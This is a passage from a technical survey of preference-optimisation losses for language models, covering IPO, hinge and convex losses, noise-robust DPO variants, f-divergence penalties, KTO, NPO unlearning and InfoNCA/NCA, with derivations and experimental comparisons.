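where τ has the role that β has in RLHF. If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the first term is the reward of y minus the average reward under μ. That average is a constant, so the objective is the RLHF objective.

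Setting Ψ(q) = q instead gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). The reward of a response is then its win rate against μ, written P(y ≻ μ), which always lies between 0 and 1. By the usual formula for the optimal policy, the margin between two responses is

h*(y, y′) = (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ)) / τ

This can never exceed 1/τ, however certain the judges are.

To find this policy without reinforcement learning, IPO minimises the squared distance between the policy's margin and the optimal one:

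E_{y,y′∼μ} [(h(y, y′) − (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ))/τ)²]

The minimum is unique if μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses. If μ gives zero probability to some responses that π_ref can produce, IPO leaves their probabilities undetermined, as DPO does.

Nobody knows the win rates, but a single judgement can stand in for them. Let I be 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 otherwise, and replace the difference in win rates by I. Expanding the square shows that only the product of h and I could cause trouble. Write s(y) for the log-ratio of y and p(y) for P(y ≻ μ), so that h = s(y) − s(y′). Then

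E[h · I] = E[s(y) p(y)] − E[s(y′)(1 − p(y′))] = E[(2p(y) − 1) s(y)]

E[h · (p(y) − p(y′))] = 2E[s(y) p(y)] − 2E[s(y)] E[p(y)] = E[(2p(y) − 1) s(y)]

The second line holds because the average win rate of μ against itself is 1/2. The two expectations agree, so the substitution changes the loss only by a constant. The substitution requires y and y′ to be independent draws from the same distribution, which they aren't when one comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one.

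Each recorded pair supplies two terms, one with the chosen response first (I = 1) and one with it second (I = 0). Their average is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss, (h − 1/(2τ))².

### How IPO's push differs from DPO's

The gradient weight of IPO is −dℓ/dh = 1/τ − 2h. At τ = 0.1, it falls linearly from 10 at h = 0 to zero at h = 5. It then becomes negative, so the update lowers the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. With β = 0.1, DPO's σ(−m) falls only from 0.50 to 0.38 over the same range, and DPO continues to widen the margin beyond it.

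For an isolated pair in which a fraction p of judges prefer the first response, the IPO loss is minimised at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, this margin is 3 when p is 80%, 4.9 at 99% and 5 at 100%, all far below the DPO margins at β = 0.1.

Equal values of τ and β don't give equal regularisation, however, because a win rate and a Bradley–Terry reward have different scales. For preferences close to 50%, the DPO margin is about 4(p − ½)/β and the IPO margin is (p − ½)/τ. IPO with τ = 0.025 therefore gives close preferences about the same margin as DPO with β = 0.1, but its maximum margin is then 20, compared with 5 at τ = 0.1. Papers also scale the loss differently. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses (m − 1/2)², while other papers use (m − 1)². With β = 0.1, the first has its minimum at h = 5 and the second at h = 10.

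Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems without prompts. When there are two responses, the reference model is uniform and the first response is always preferred, DPO ends with probabilities of 1 and 0 for any τ. IPO gives the first response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.99 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10.

They then trained a policy on three responses, a, b and c, with one recorded comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. After 18,000 steps of Adam, DPO had put almost all the probability on a for every τ. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as τ increased. At τ = 1, its exact optimum gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

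Azar and colleagues also test a response that never wins. They report that DPO drives its probability to zero at any τ, while IPO lowers it gradually. The argument is sound, since lowering the probability of a response that always loses always reduces the DPO loss. But the dataset printed for this test is probably a misprint, because it contains one win for each of two responses, and both losses are then lowest at h = 0. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, the rejected response never wins and the chosen one never loses, so the situation is common.

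The last test has four responses and a partly cyclic set of preferences. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.99, and response 4 beats each of the others with probability 0.75. At τ = 0.1, Azar and colleagues found that IPO picked response 4 and DPO picked response 1, which they attribute to the way log-odds stretch the 0.99 preference. The probabilities they report don't support that explanation. If all pairs occur equally often and the reference model is uniform, the DPO optimum ranks responses by average win rate, as IPO does, and response 4 has an average win rate of 75%, compared with 50% for response 1. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that IPO bounds the margin than that it is better at choosing the best response.

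IPO also has an online version, in which both responses come from the current policy. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the optimum of online IPO is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither could do better by changing alone. Each policy is rewarded for winning comparisons and is subject to a KL penalty. Online DPO generally has a different solution, and under Bradley–Terry the RLHF optimum is one of online DPO's stationary points.

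### The hinge loss and the convex family

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines. Its original form has no reference model and includes a supervised term, but the version usually compared with DPO is

max(0, 1 − m)

The hinge loss gives every pair the same gradient weight, β, until m reaches 1, and zero weight after that. At β = 0.1, the cutoff is h = 10. If judges disagree about a pair, the expected loss is lowest at m = 1 whenever more than half of them prefer w, so the loss leads to the same margin whether 51% or 99% of them prefer w.

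Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place these losses in one family. Fitting a reward model is a binary classification problem, so any suitable classification loss f gives a preference loss f(βh). They require f to be convex and to slope downwards at zero. The table shows the gradient weight of each loss relative to its own value at h = 0, with β = τ = 0.1:

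| Loss | Formula | h = −20 | h = 0 | h = 5 | h = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.8 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Squared (IPO) | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 5.0 | 1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | 3.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 7.4 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | 0.74 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

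The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it with the others. Its weight peaks at m = −0.69 and falls as m becomes more negative, so pairs that the implicit reward misorders badly get less weight. This is why the loss tolerates outliers in ordinary classification.

Near the reference model, all the smooth losses behave like a squared loss:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) βh + ½ f″(0) β²h²

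The linear term widens the margin, and the quadratic term limits it. Their relative strength depends on β|f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is β/2 for the logistic loss and β for the squared loss (m − 1)². DPO, which uses the logistic loss, therefore needs about twice the β to limit the margin as strongly as the squared loss does. This difference grows at larger margins, because the logistic loss never pushes the margin down.

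The quadratic term applies only to responses in the dataset. The gradient of the KL penalty has a similar squared form, but it averages over the policy's own responses. When Tang and colleagues trained a summarisation model with the squared loss, the quadratic term and the KL divergence rose together while β was large and the policy stayed near the reference model. At small β they were much less closely related. A bounded margin on the dataset's pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence.

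Their main experiment compared the losses over a wide range of β. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the true judge, and the team evaluated checkpoints every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. For each loss, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and the peaks were about equally high at about the same divergence. The two squared losses did best near β = 1 and most of the others near β = 10. With PaLM 2 as the judge of 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. These results cover one task and models from 2024, but they suggest that much of one loss's advantage over another can disappear once β is chosen separately for each.

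### Wrong labels

Suppose an annotator has accidentally swapped the two responses in a pair. As the policy learns from similar pairs with correct labels, it raises the better response relative to the worse one, so the margin of the swapped pair becomes negative. If the correct pairs reach m = 3, each has a gradient weight σ(−m) of 0.05, while the swapped pair at m = −3 has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times as large. *ROPO* (2024) identifies this as a way DPO's weighting can amplify noise. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset are noisy, so such pairs may be common.

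Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing. (It is unrelated to controlled DPO, which changes the balance of positive and negative learning during training.) It assumes that a fraction ε of labels are wrong and mixes the losses for both orders:

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The weight, before the factor of β, is (1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m) = σ(−m) − ε. For ε = 0.1 it reaches zero at m = log 9 ≈ 2.2, which is h = 22 at β = 0.1, and it is negative for larger m. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) accordingly describes the method as training towards a fixed distance from the reference model. Like IPO, the method keeps the margin finite even when every label agrees.

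Smoothing doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels, though. Suppose the true preference is 80%, so the correct scaled margin is 1.39. Random flips at a rate of 10% lower the observed preference to 74% and the DPO optimum to 1.05. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers it again, to 0.81.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the loss for the opposite order instead of adding it:

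[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This robust loss, averaged over random label flips at rate ε, equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so its optimal margin is again 1.39. Its weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), or σ(−m) + 0.125 for ε = 0.1. The weight never falls to zero, and the loss has no lower bound on a pair whose labels all agree. Robust DPO therefore relies on contradictory labels elsewhere in the data to keep margins finite.

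The three weights have different effects on the balance between correct and swapped pairs. At ε = 0.3, compare a correct pair at m = 0.5 with a swapped one at m = −0.5:

| Loss | Weight, correct pair | Weight, swapped pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 1.13 | 1.37 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.08 | 0.32 | 4.2 |

Subtracting the same amount from both weights makes the swapped pair relatively more influential, and adding an amount makes it less so.

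The losses rank in the same order in experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO on clean labels also achieved 0.99. So IPO's bounded margin did not protect it from the flipped labels in this experiment. Smoothing isn't harmful in every pipeline, however. When the team used the smoothed loss to fit a reward model for PPO, the reward rose from 0.78 to 0.87.

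A newer test gives the same ranking on a more recent model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.01. They gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels:

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
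|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two methods adjust the loss for each pair separately. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and replaces σ(m) in the loss with wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m). At w = 1 this is DPO, at w = ½ the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 its label is reversed. The reliability stays at 1 when the policy's preference matches the label and falls when it strongly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO instead mixes the losses for a correct, a swapped and a tied label, in proportions that depend on the margin.

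Neither method's success seems to come mainly from identifying mislabelled pairs. RW-DPO marked only about 30% of the flipped pairs as suspect, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections over correct and flipped pairs alike and still did equally well. Both also beat DPO when the researchers flipped no labels. Part of that gain may come from noise already in UltraFeedback, and part may be a general benefit of training less strongly on pairs whose margin stays low.

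Luo and colleagues show that even a method that knows the true scaled margin m must misclassify a fraction 1/(1 + e^|m|) of labels if correct and swapped labels are equally likely beforehand. This fraction is 12% at a margin of 2. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also estimates a flip probability for each pair. It gives a pair zero weight when this probability is 0.5 and reverses the update when it is higher, but any such estimate will be unreliable when the preference is close.

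Ties cause a milder version of the same problem, since an annotator who must choose will pick a response almost at random. Chen and colleagues added nearly equal pairs to DPO data for translation and summarisation. The policy stayed closer to the reference model, as the formula for the optimal margin predicts for p = 0.5, but translations and summaries got worse at almost every KL divergence. They then labelled the ties and trained on them with a separate loss. In the version based on the Rao–Kupper model of ties, a clear preference has the weight σ(α − m) and a tie has the weight σ(α − m) − σ(α + m), with α = log 3. The weight of a tie is zero at m = 0 and −0.67 at m = 2, so the tie loss pushes the margin back towards zero. With labelled ties, the extra pairs no longer reduced performance.

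### Changing the divergence

The losses so far apply a new function to an unchanged log-ratio margin. Changing the penalty in the original objective alters the log-ratio itself. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and replace the KL divergence with an f-divergence, E_{y∼π_ref}[f(z)], for some convex function f. With a Lagrange multiplier μ, as in the KL case, the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) − β f′(z) + μ = 0

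The multiplier cancels within a pair, as β log Z(x) does in DPO, provided that the optimal policy gives both responses a positive probability. The result is the f-DPO loss from *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023):

−log σ(β f′(z_w) − β f′(z_l))

For the usual KL penalty, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which gives DPO. For other choices, the chain rule multiplies the push on each response by z f″(z):

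| Penalty | In place of log z | Push factor | z = 10 | z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in DPO | log z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −1/z | 1/z | 0.1 | 10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2z/(1 + z)) | 1/(1 + z) | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| χ² plus KL, as in χPO | z + log z | 1 + z | 11 | 1.1 |

If the chosen response has become ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, DPO pushes on both equally. With the KL divergence reversed, the push against the rejected response is 100 times as strong as the push towards the chosen one. With χPO, the push towards the chosen response is ten times as strong as the push against the rejected one. SquaredPO, the loss that reduced likelihood displacement, has the same form, with f(z) = ½(log z)².

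*Beyond Reverse KL* reports that the reverse KL penalty used in DPO usually gave the best alignment but reduced the variety of responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes this to reverse KL being mode-seeking, which lets a policy concentrate on a few good responses. Other divergences let developers trade some alignment for variety.

χPO addresses overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in what it has learned from limited data. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it. The reason is visible in the cost of a single response. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, its log-ratio is only 6.9, whereas z is 1,000. Suppose one response keeps its reference probability and another has a reward higher by 1, with β = 0.1. DPO's optimum makes the second response e^10,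 or about 22,000, times as likely as the reference model does. Under χPO, z + log z must equal 11, so z is only 8.8.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's performance depends on how well the data cover one good policy, whereas guarantees for many offline methods require the data to cover every policy that training might reach. But the extra term acts only on responses that have become more likely. In the Pythia-410M run where chosen and rejected responses both became much less likely, z would be below 0.00001 for an average response of either kind, and χPO's margin would be almost identical to DPO's. χPO therefore can't be expected to reverse that kind of displacement.

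Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO, IPO, the convex family and f-DPO share a limitation. When the reference model is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others, then under mild assumptions any of these losses that improves the policy on the poor prompts must make it worse on the ideal ones. For example, suppose judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, and the reference model already produces A 80% of the time and B 20%. DPO at β = 1 raises A to 94%, and IPO at τ = 1 raises it to 84%. This happens because these losses measure change from the reference model, regardless of whether any change was needed. The objection rests on Hu and colleagues' view that an ideal policy reproduces human preferences in proportion, whereas the RLHF objective rewards the policy for producing A more often than that.

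## Losses for single responses and for larger sets

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but feedback often comes in other forms. A user may approve or reject a single answer, a developer may want a model to forget a text, and a judge may score four responses at once. A loss for single responses has no second response to compare against, so it must measure each log-ratio against something else. KTO uses an estimate of the policy's average log-ratio, and NPO uses only the reference model. InfoNCA and NCA accept any number of scored responses.

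### KTO: good and bad examples

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses with a label of good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, base it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them. The original formula for this value raises gains and losses to a power, which makes training numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic function instead. If s is the log-ratio of a response and z_0 is the reference point, the losses are

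good example: λ_D [1 − σ(β(s − z_0))]

bad example: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z_0 − s))]

The coefficients λ_D and λ_U set the importance of good and bad examples, and both are 1 by default.

In theory, z_0 is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Measuring it requires sampling responses from the policy, which is slow, so KTO estimates z_0 from the batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0, then z_0 is 1, and a good response with s = 5 is 4 nats above the reference point. The correctly matched responses would give a worse estimate, because annotators often picked them as unusually good or bad. The estimate is still biased, because the mismatched responses are not samples from the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues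 suggest setting z_0 to zero if the model has already had SFT on the good examples.

To find the gradient weight, let u = β(s − z_0). The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)σ(−u), and the gradient calculation treats z_0 as a constant, so for a good example

dℓ/ds = −λ_D β σ(u) σ(−u)

For a bad example the sign is positive and λ_U replaces λ_D. The label therefore sets the direction of the update, and the distance from the reference point sets its size. The next table compares this weight with DPO's, leaving out β and λ:

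| u for a good example, or m for a pair | KTO, σ(u)σ(−u) | DPO, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO and KTO give almost the same weight to examples that the policy already gets clearly right. For an example that the policy gets badly wrong, DPO's weight is close to its maximum and KTO's is close to zero.

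Raising the log-ratios of all responses also raises z_0 and leaves the loss unchanged, so Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that z_0 also discourages crude changes. However, no gradient passes through z_0, so the update still pushes up the log-ratio of every good response, and z_0 only affects which examples get the most weight.

### Noisy labels and hard examples

A response labelled good but with a very low log-ratio may be mislabelled, and training on it with KTO then does little damage. KTO also tolerates random label errors more generally if λ_D = λ_U, because a good and a bad label on the same response then produce updates of equal size in opposite directions. If a random fraction ε of labels are wrong, the expected update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of labels flipped, the expected update is 60% smaller but has the same direction. Under DPO, by contrast, random flips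 move the optimum.

The same weight is a disadvantage when an example is correct but hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may underfit complex preferences because it gives such examples almost no weight, and they suggest a lower β and more epochs. A good response 40 nats below the reference point has 7% of the maximum weight at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.01. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better than KTO on preference data with little noise and few contradictions.

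KTO also differs from DPO when judges disagree. In the earlier example, judges prefer w to l 80% of the time, but DPO at β = 1 stops with l still 12.5 times as likely as w, because the reference model strongly favours l. If the same judgements become separate examples for KTO, 80% of the labels on w are good and 20% are bad, so on balance KTO always pushes w upwards, and w eventually becomes the more likely response. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as a better worst-case outcome. But DPO's result is the RLHF optimum for these preferences, and KTO would keep moving towards w indefinitely even if only 51% of judges preferred it, so whether KTO's behaviour is better depends on how much one trusts the reference model.

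### Evidence on KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example and compared KTO with DPO on Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size. On Llama 7B, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples and raised λ_D to 13.3 to compensate. With Mistral 7B on the OpenAssistant dataset, human judges preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's own in 73% of comparisons, and DPO's responses to the dataset's own in 62%.

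Their ablations test the shape of the weight more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT model on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Loss | Weight on a good example | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no further training | – | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | σ(−m) for the pair | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | σ(u)σ(−u) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
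| KTO with z_0 = 0 | the same, with its peak at s = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ | σ(−u) | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a linear value | constant | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Giving KTO a DPO-like weight removed nearly all of its advantage, which suggests KTO's low weight on the worst errors helped. A constant weight ruined performance on BIG-Bench Hard, much as removing the weight from DPO produced meaningless text. KTO's settings mattered almost as much as the shape of the weight. At β = 0.5 its GSM8K score was only 45.0, and at λ_D = 0.5 its BIG-Bench Hard score fell to 30.5. KTO is still used for data without natural pairs. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

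### NPO: training a model to forget

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples, called the forget set. Retraining without those examples would achieve this, but it usually takes too much compute. Gradient ascent takes less. It minimises log π(y|x) on the forget set, which reverses cross-entropy training, and the weight on its gradient is always 1. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that nothing in this loss stops the likelihood from falling, and that continued training can quickly damage the model's behaviour on other data.

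Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat each forget example as a rejected response with no chosen one. Removing the chosen response's term from the DPO margin leaves m = −βs. With a scale factor of 2/β, the negative preference optimisation (NPO) loss is

−(2/β) log σ(−βs) = (2/β) log(1 + (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β)

Its derivative with respect to s is

dℓ/ds = (2/β) · β σ(βs) = 2σ(βs)

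The gradient is therefore that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(βs). Because s is zero before training, the weight starts at 1 and falls as the response becomes less likely:

| Loss | s = 0 | s = −5 | s = −20 | s = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.013 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | ≈ 0 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00009 |
| NPO, β = 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

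As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 at any fixed log-ratio and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Expanding the loss for small β shows the same thing:

(2/β) log(1 + e^(βs)) ≈ (2/β) log 2 + s + βs²/4

The first term is a constant, the last one vanishes with β, and s is log π(y|x) minus another constant.

For any positive β, the loss can't fall below zero, and the policy moves away from the reference model much more slowly than under gradient ascent. For logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. For example, suppose that each unit of training at full weight lowers a response's log-probability by 1 nat. After 100 units, gradient ascent has lowered it by 100 nats and NPO with β = 0.1 by 29. After 1,000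 units, the reductions are 1,000 and 53 nats.

### Unlearning experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO with Llama 2 7B on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They first trained the model on all the authors, then used NPO to make it forget some of them. A statistical test compares the result with a model trained only on the other authors, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. This is a fairly weak standard, since a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models.

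When the task was to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed the test. At 10%, only NPO with an added cross-entropy loss on the retained data both passed and largely preserved the model's other abilities. With a larger weight on this retain loss, the same method passed at 50% and 90%.

The retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, like a model that was never trained on data about the authors. Gradient ascent often produced gibberish. Methods that trained the model to reply "I don't know", including DPO with that reply as the chosen response, made it give the same reply to questions about common knowledge.

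NPO protected the model much less well in a later comparison. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 58.5% before unlearning to 43.7% after NPO. Gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered it to 42.6%, so NPO's weight made little difference. RMU, which alters the model's internal representations instead of lowering the probability of responses, lowered accuracy only to 57.5%.

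### Critiques and successors of NPO

NPO gives every example a weight of 1 at the start, however well the model has memorised it, so its first updates are those of gradient ascent. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) attributes some of NPO's weaknesses to a bias from the reference model and proposes SimNPO, which replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives its loss as

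−(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − γ)

where |y| is the length of the response and γ is usually 0. If p̄ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the weight is 2p̄^β/(1 + p̄^β), divided by |y|. At β = 1, and before the division by length, a response with p̄ = 0.9 has a weight of 0.95 and one with p̄ = 0.3 has 0.46. SimNPO thus distinguishes between well-memorised and poorly memorised responses from the first step.

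In the paper that proposed it, SimNPO did better than NPO on three unlearning benchmarks, and its unlearning was harder to undo by retraining on a few forgotten examples. But SimNPO has no reference model, so nothing in its forget loss keeps the policy near its starting point. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that SimNPO greatly reduced the model's general usefulness even with a retain loss. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, MMLU accuracy after SimNPO was 49.5%, higher than after NPO but still 9 points below the original model's, which is consistent with both results.

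Another criticism is that NPO can stop too early. According to *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), its weak updates can leave unwanted knowledge in place, and the loss doesn't specify what the model should forget. The problem is worse for long texts because NPO uses the probability of the whole response. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10% less likely, the log-ratio is −21 and the weight at β = 0.1 falls to 0.22, although the model may still reproduce most of the text. *CALIBURN* (2026) likewise criticises NPO and SimNPO for applying one weight to the whole response.

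*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) therefore applies NPO's weight to each token separately. At β = 1, this improved unlearning with negligible damage to the model's other abilities. At β = 0.1, the model forgot more, but the weights stayed closer to 1 and its other abilities were again at risk. Also weighting tokens by their probability made training more stable but weakened the forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) cites evidence that weighting tokens by their probability works better than NPO's weighting of whole responses, but finds that both kinds of method can produce spurious unlearning, in which the model only seems to have forgotten. The squeezing effect may be one reason, because the answer that gains probability may be a paraphrase of the same fact. The stable movement towards particular alternatives that Wang and colleagues observed under NPO is therefore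 not always desirable.

### InfoNCA: several scored responses

UltraFeedback contains four scored responses to each prompt. DPO usually trains on the best response and one other, so it discards two responses and all the scores. Ranking losses can use the whole set. Besides the Plackett–Luce version of DPO, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes RRHF, which penalises every pair in which the response with the lower reward has the higher log-probability per token. RRHF uses the scores only to order the responses.

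Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the scores themselves. Their method comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model of some data by having it distinguish the data from random noise. Suppose that one of K responses to a prompt came from the optimal policy π* and the others from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that response i came from π* is proportional to π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x). If α is the KL coefficient, this ratio equals exp(r_i/α)/Z(x), and Z(x) cancels:

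q_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

The policy makes its own prediction p_i in the same way, with its implicit reward r̂_i in place of r_i/α. The InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

−Σ_i q_i log p_i, where p_i = exp(r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(r̂_j)

The push on the log-ratio of response i is β(q_i − p_i). In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the targets at α = 1 are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The policy starts with a prediction of one third for each, so the log-ratio of C rises and those of A and B fall, with A's falling more.

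As α approaches zero, q becomes 1 for the best response and 0 for the rest. With K = 2, the loss is then −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l), the DPO loss. The pushes β(q_i − p_i) sum to zero, so InfoNCA, like DPO, fixes only the differences between implicit rewards.

InfoNCA's experiments made little use of the size of the scores. The default α was 0.01, so if the scores are used on their original scale of 0 to 10, a response that scores half a point above the next gets a target e⁵⁰ times as large. In practice, the loss then compares the best response with all the others at once.

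### NCA and absolute likelihood

NCA considers one response at a time. The response comes either from π* or from the reference model, with equal probability, and the policy has to predict which. The correct probability for π* is π*/(π* + π_ref), or σ(log(π*/π_ref)), and the policy's prediction is σ(r̂). Nobody can sample from π* directly, so the loss reweights the available responses by q_i:

−Σ_i [q_i log σ(r̂_i) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂_i)]

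The first term raises the implicit reward and the second lowers it. The push on the log-ratio is β[q_i σ(−r̂_i) − σ(r̂_i)/K], which is zero at

r̂_i = log(K q_i)

Each response has its own target. The best response has q_i of at least 1/K, so its target is never negative. These targets remove the freedom that permits displacement in DPO.

For a preference pair, with α close to zero, the target for the chosen response is log 2, or 0.69, which is a log-ratio of 6.9 at β = 0.1. The rejected response's part of the loss is −½ log σ(−r̂_l), which is the NPO loss multiplied by β/4. The pushes under DPO and NCA, before the factor of β, are:

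| r̂_w | r̂_l | DPO, chosen | DPO, rejected | NCA, chosen | NCA, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| −2 | −6 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.82 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −2 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.32 | −0.06 |

In the second row, both responses have become much less likely. DPO's gradient is small because the margin is wide, while NCA strongly pushes the chosen response's probability back up. In the third row, the chosen response has passed its target, so NCA lowers its probability.

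The derivation assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the data. If a stronger model wrote all four, a below-average response still gets a negative target, even if that response is better than anything the policy would write.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10, and AlpacaEval here is the older version, without length control:

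| Method | Responses per prompt | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
| KTO | 2 | 7.12 | 91.9 | – |
| DPO | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response against each other one | 4 | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

In human evaluation, InfoNCA and NCA did better than ordinary DPO, but so did DPO with all four responses. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra responses. KTO scored below DPO on one benchmark and above it on the other, so its large advantage on school mathematics doesn't extend to every test.

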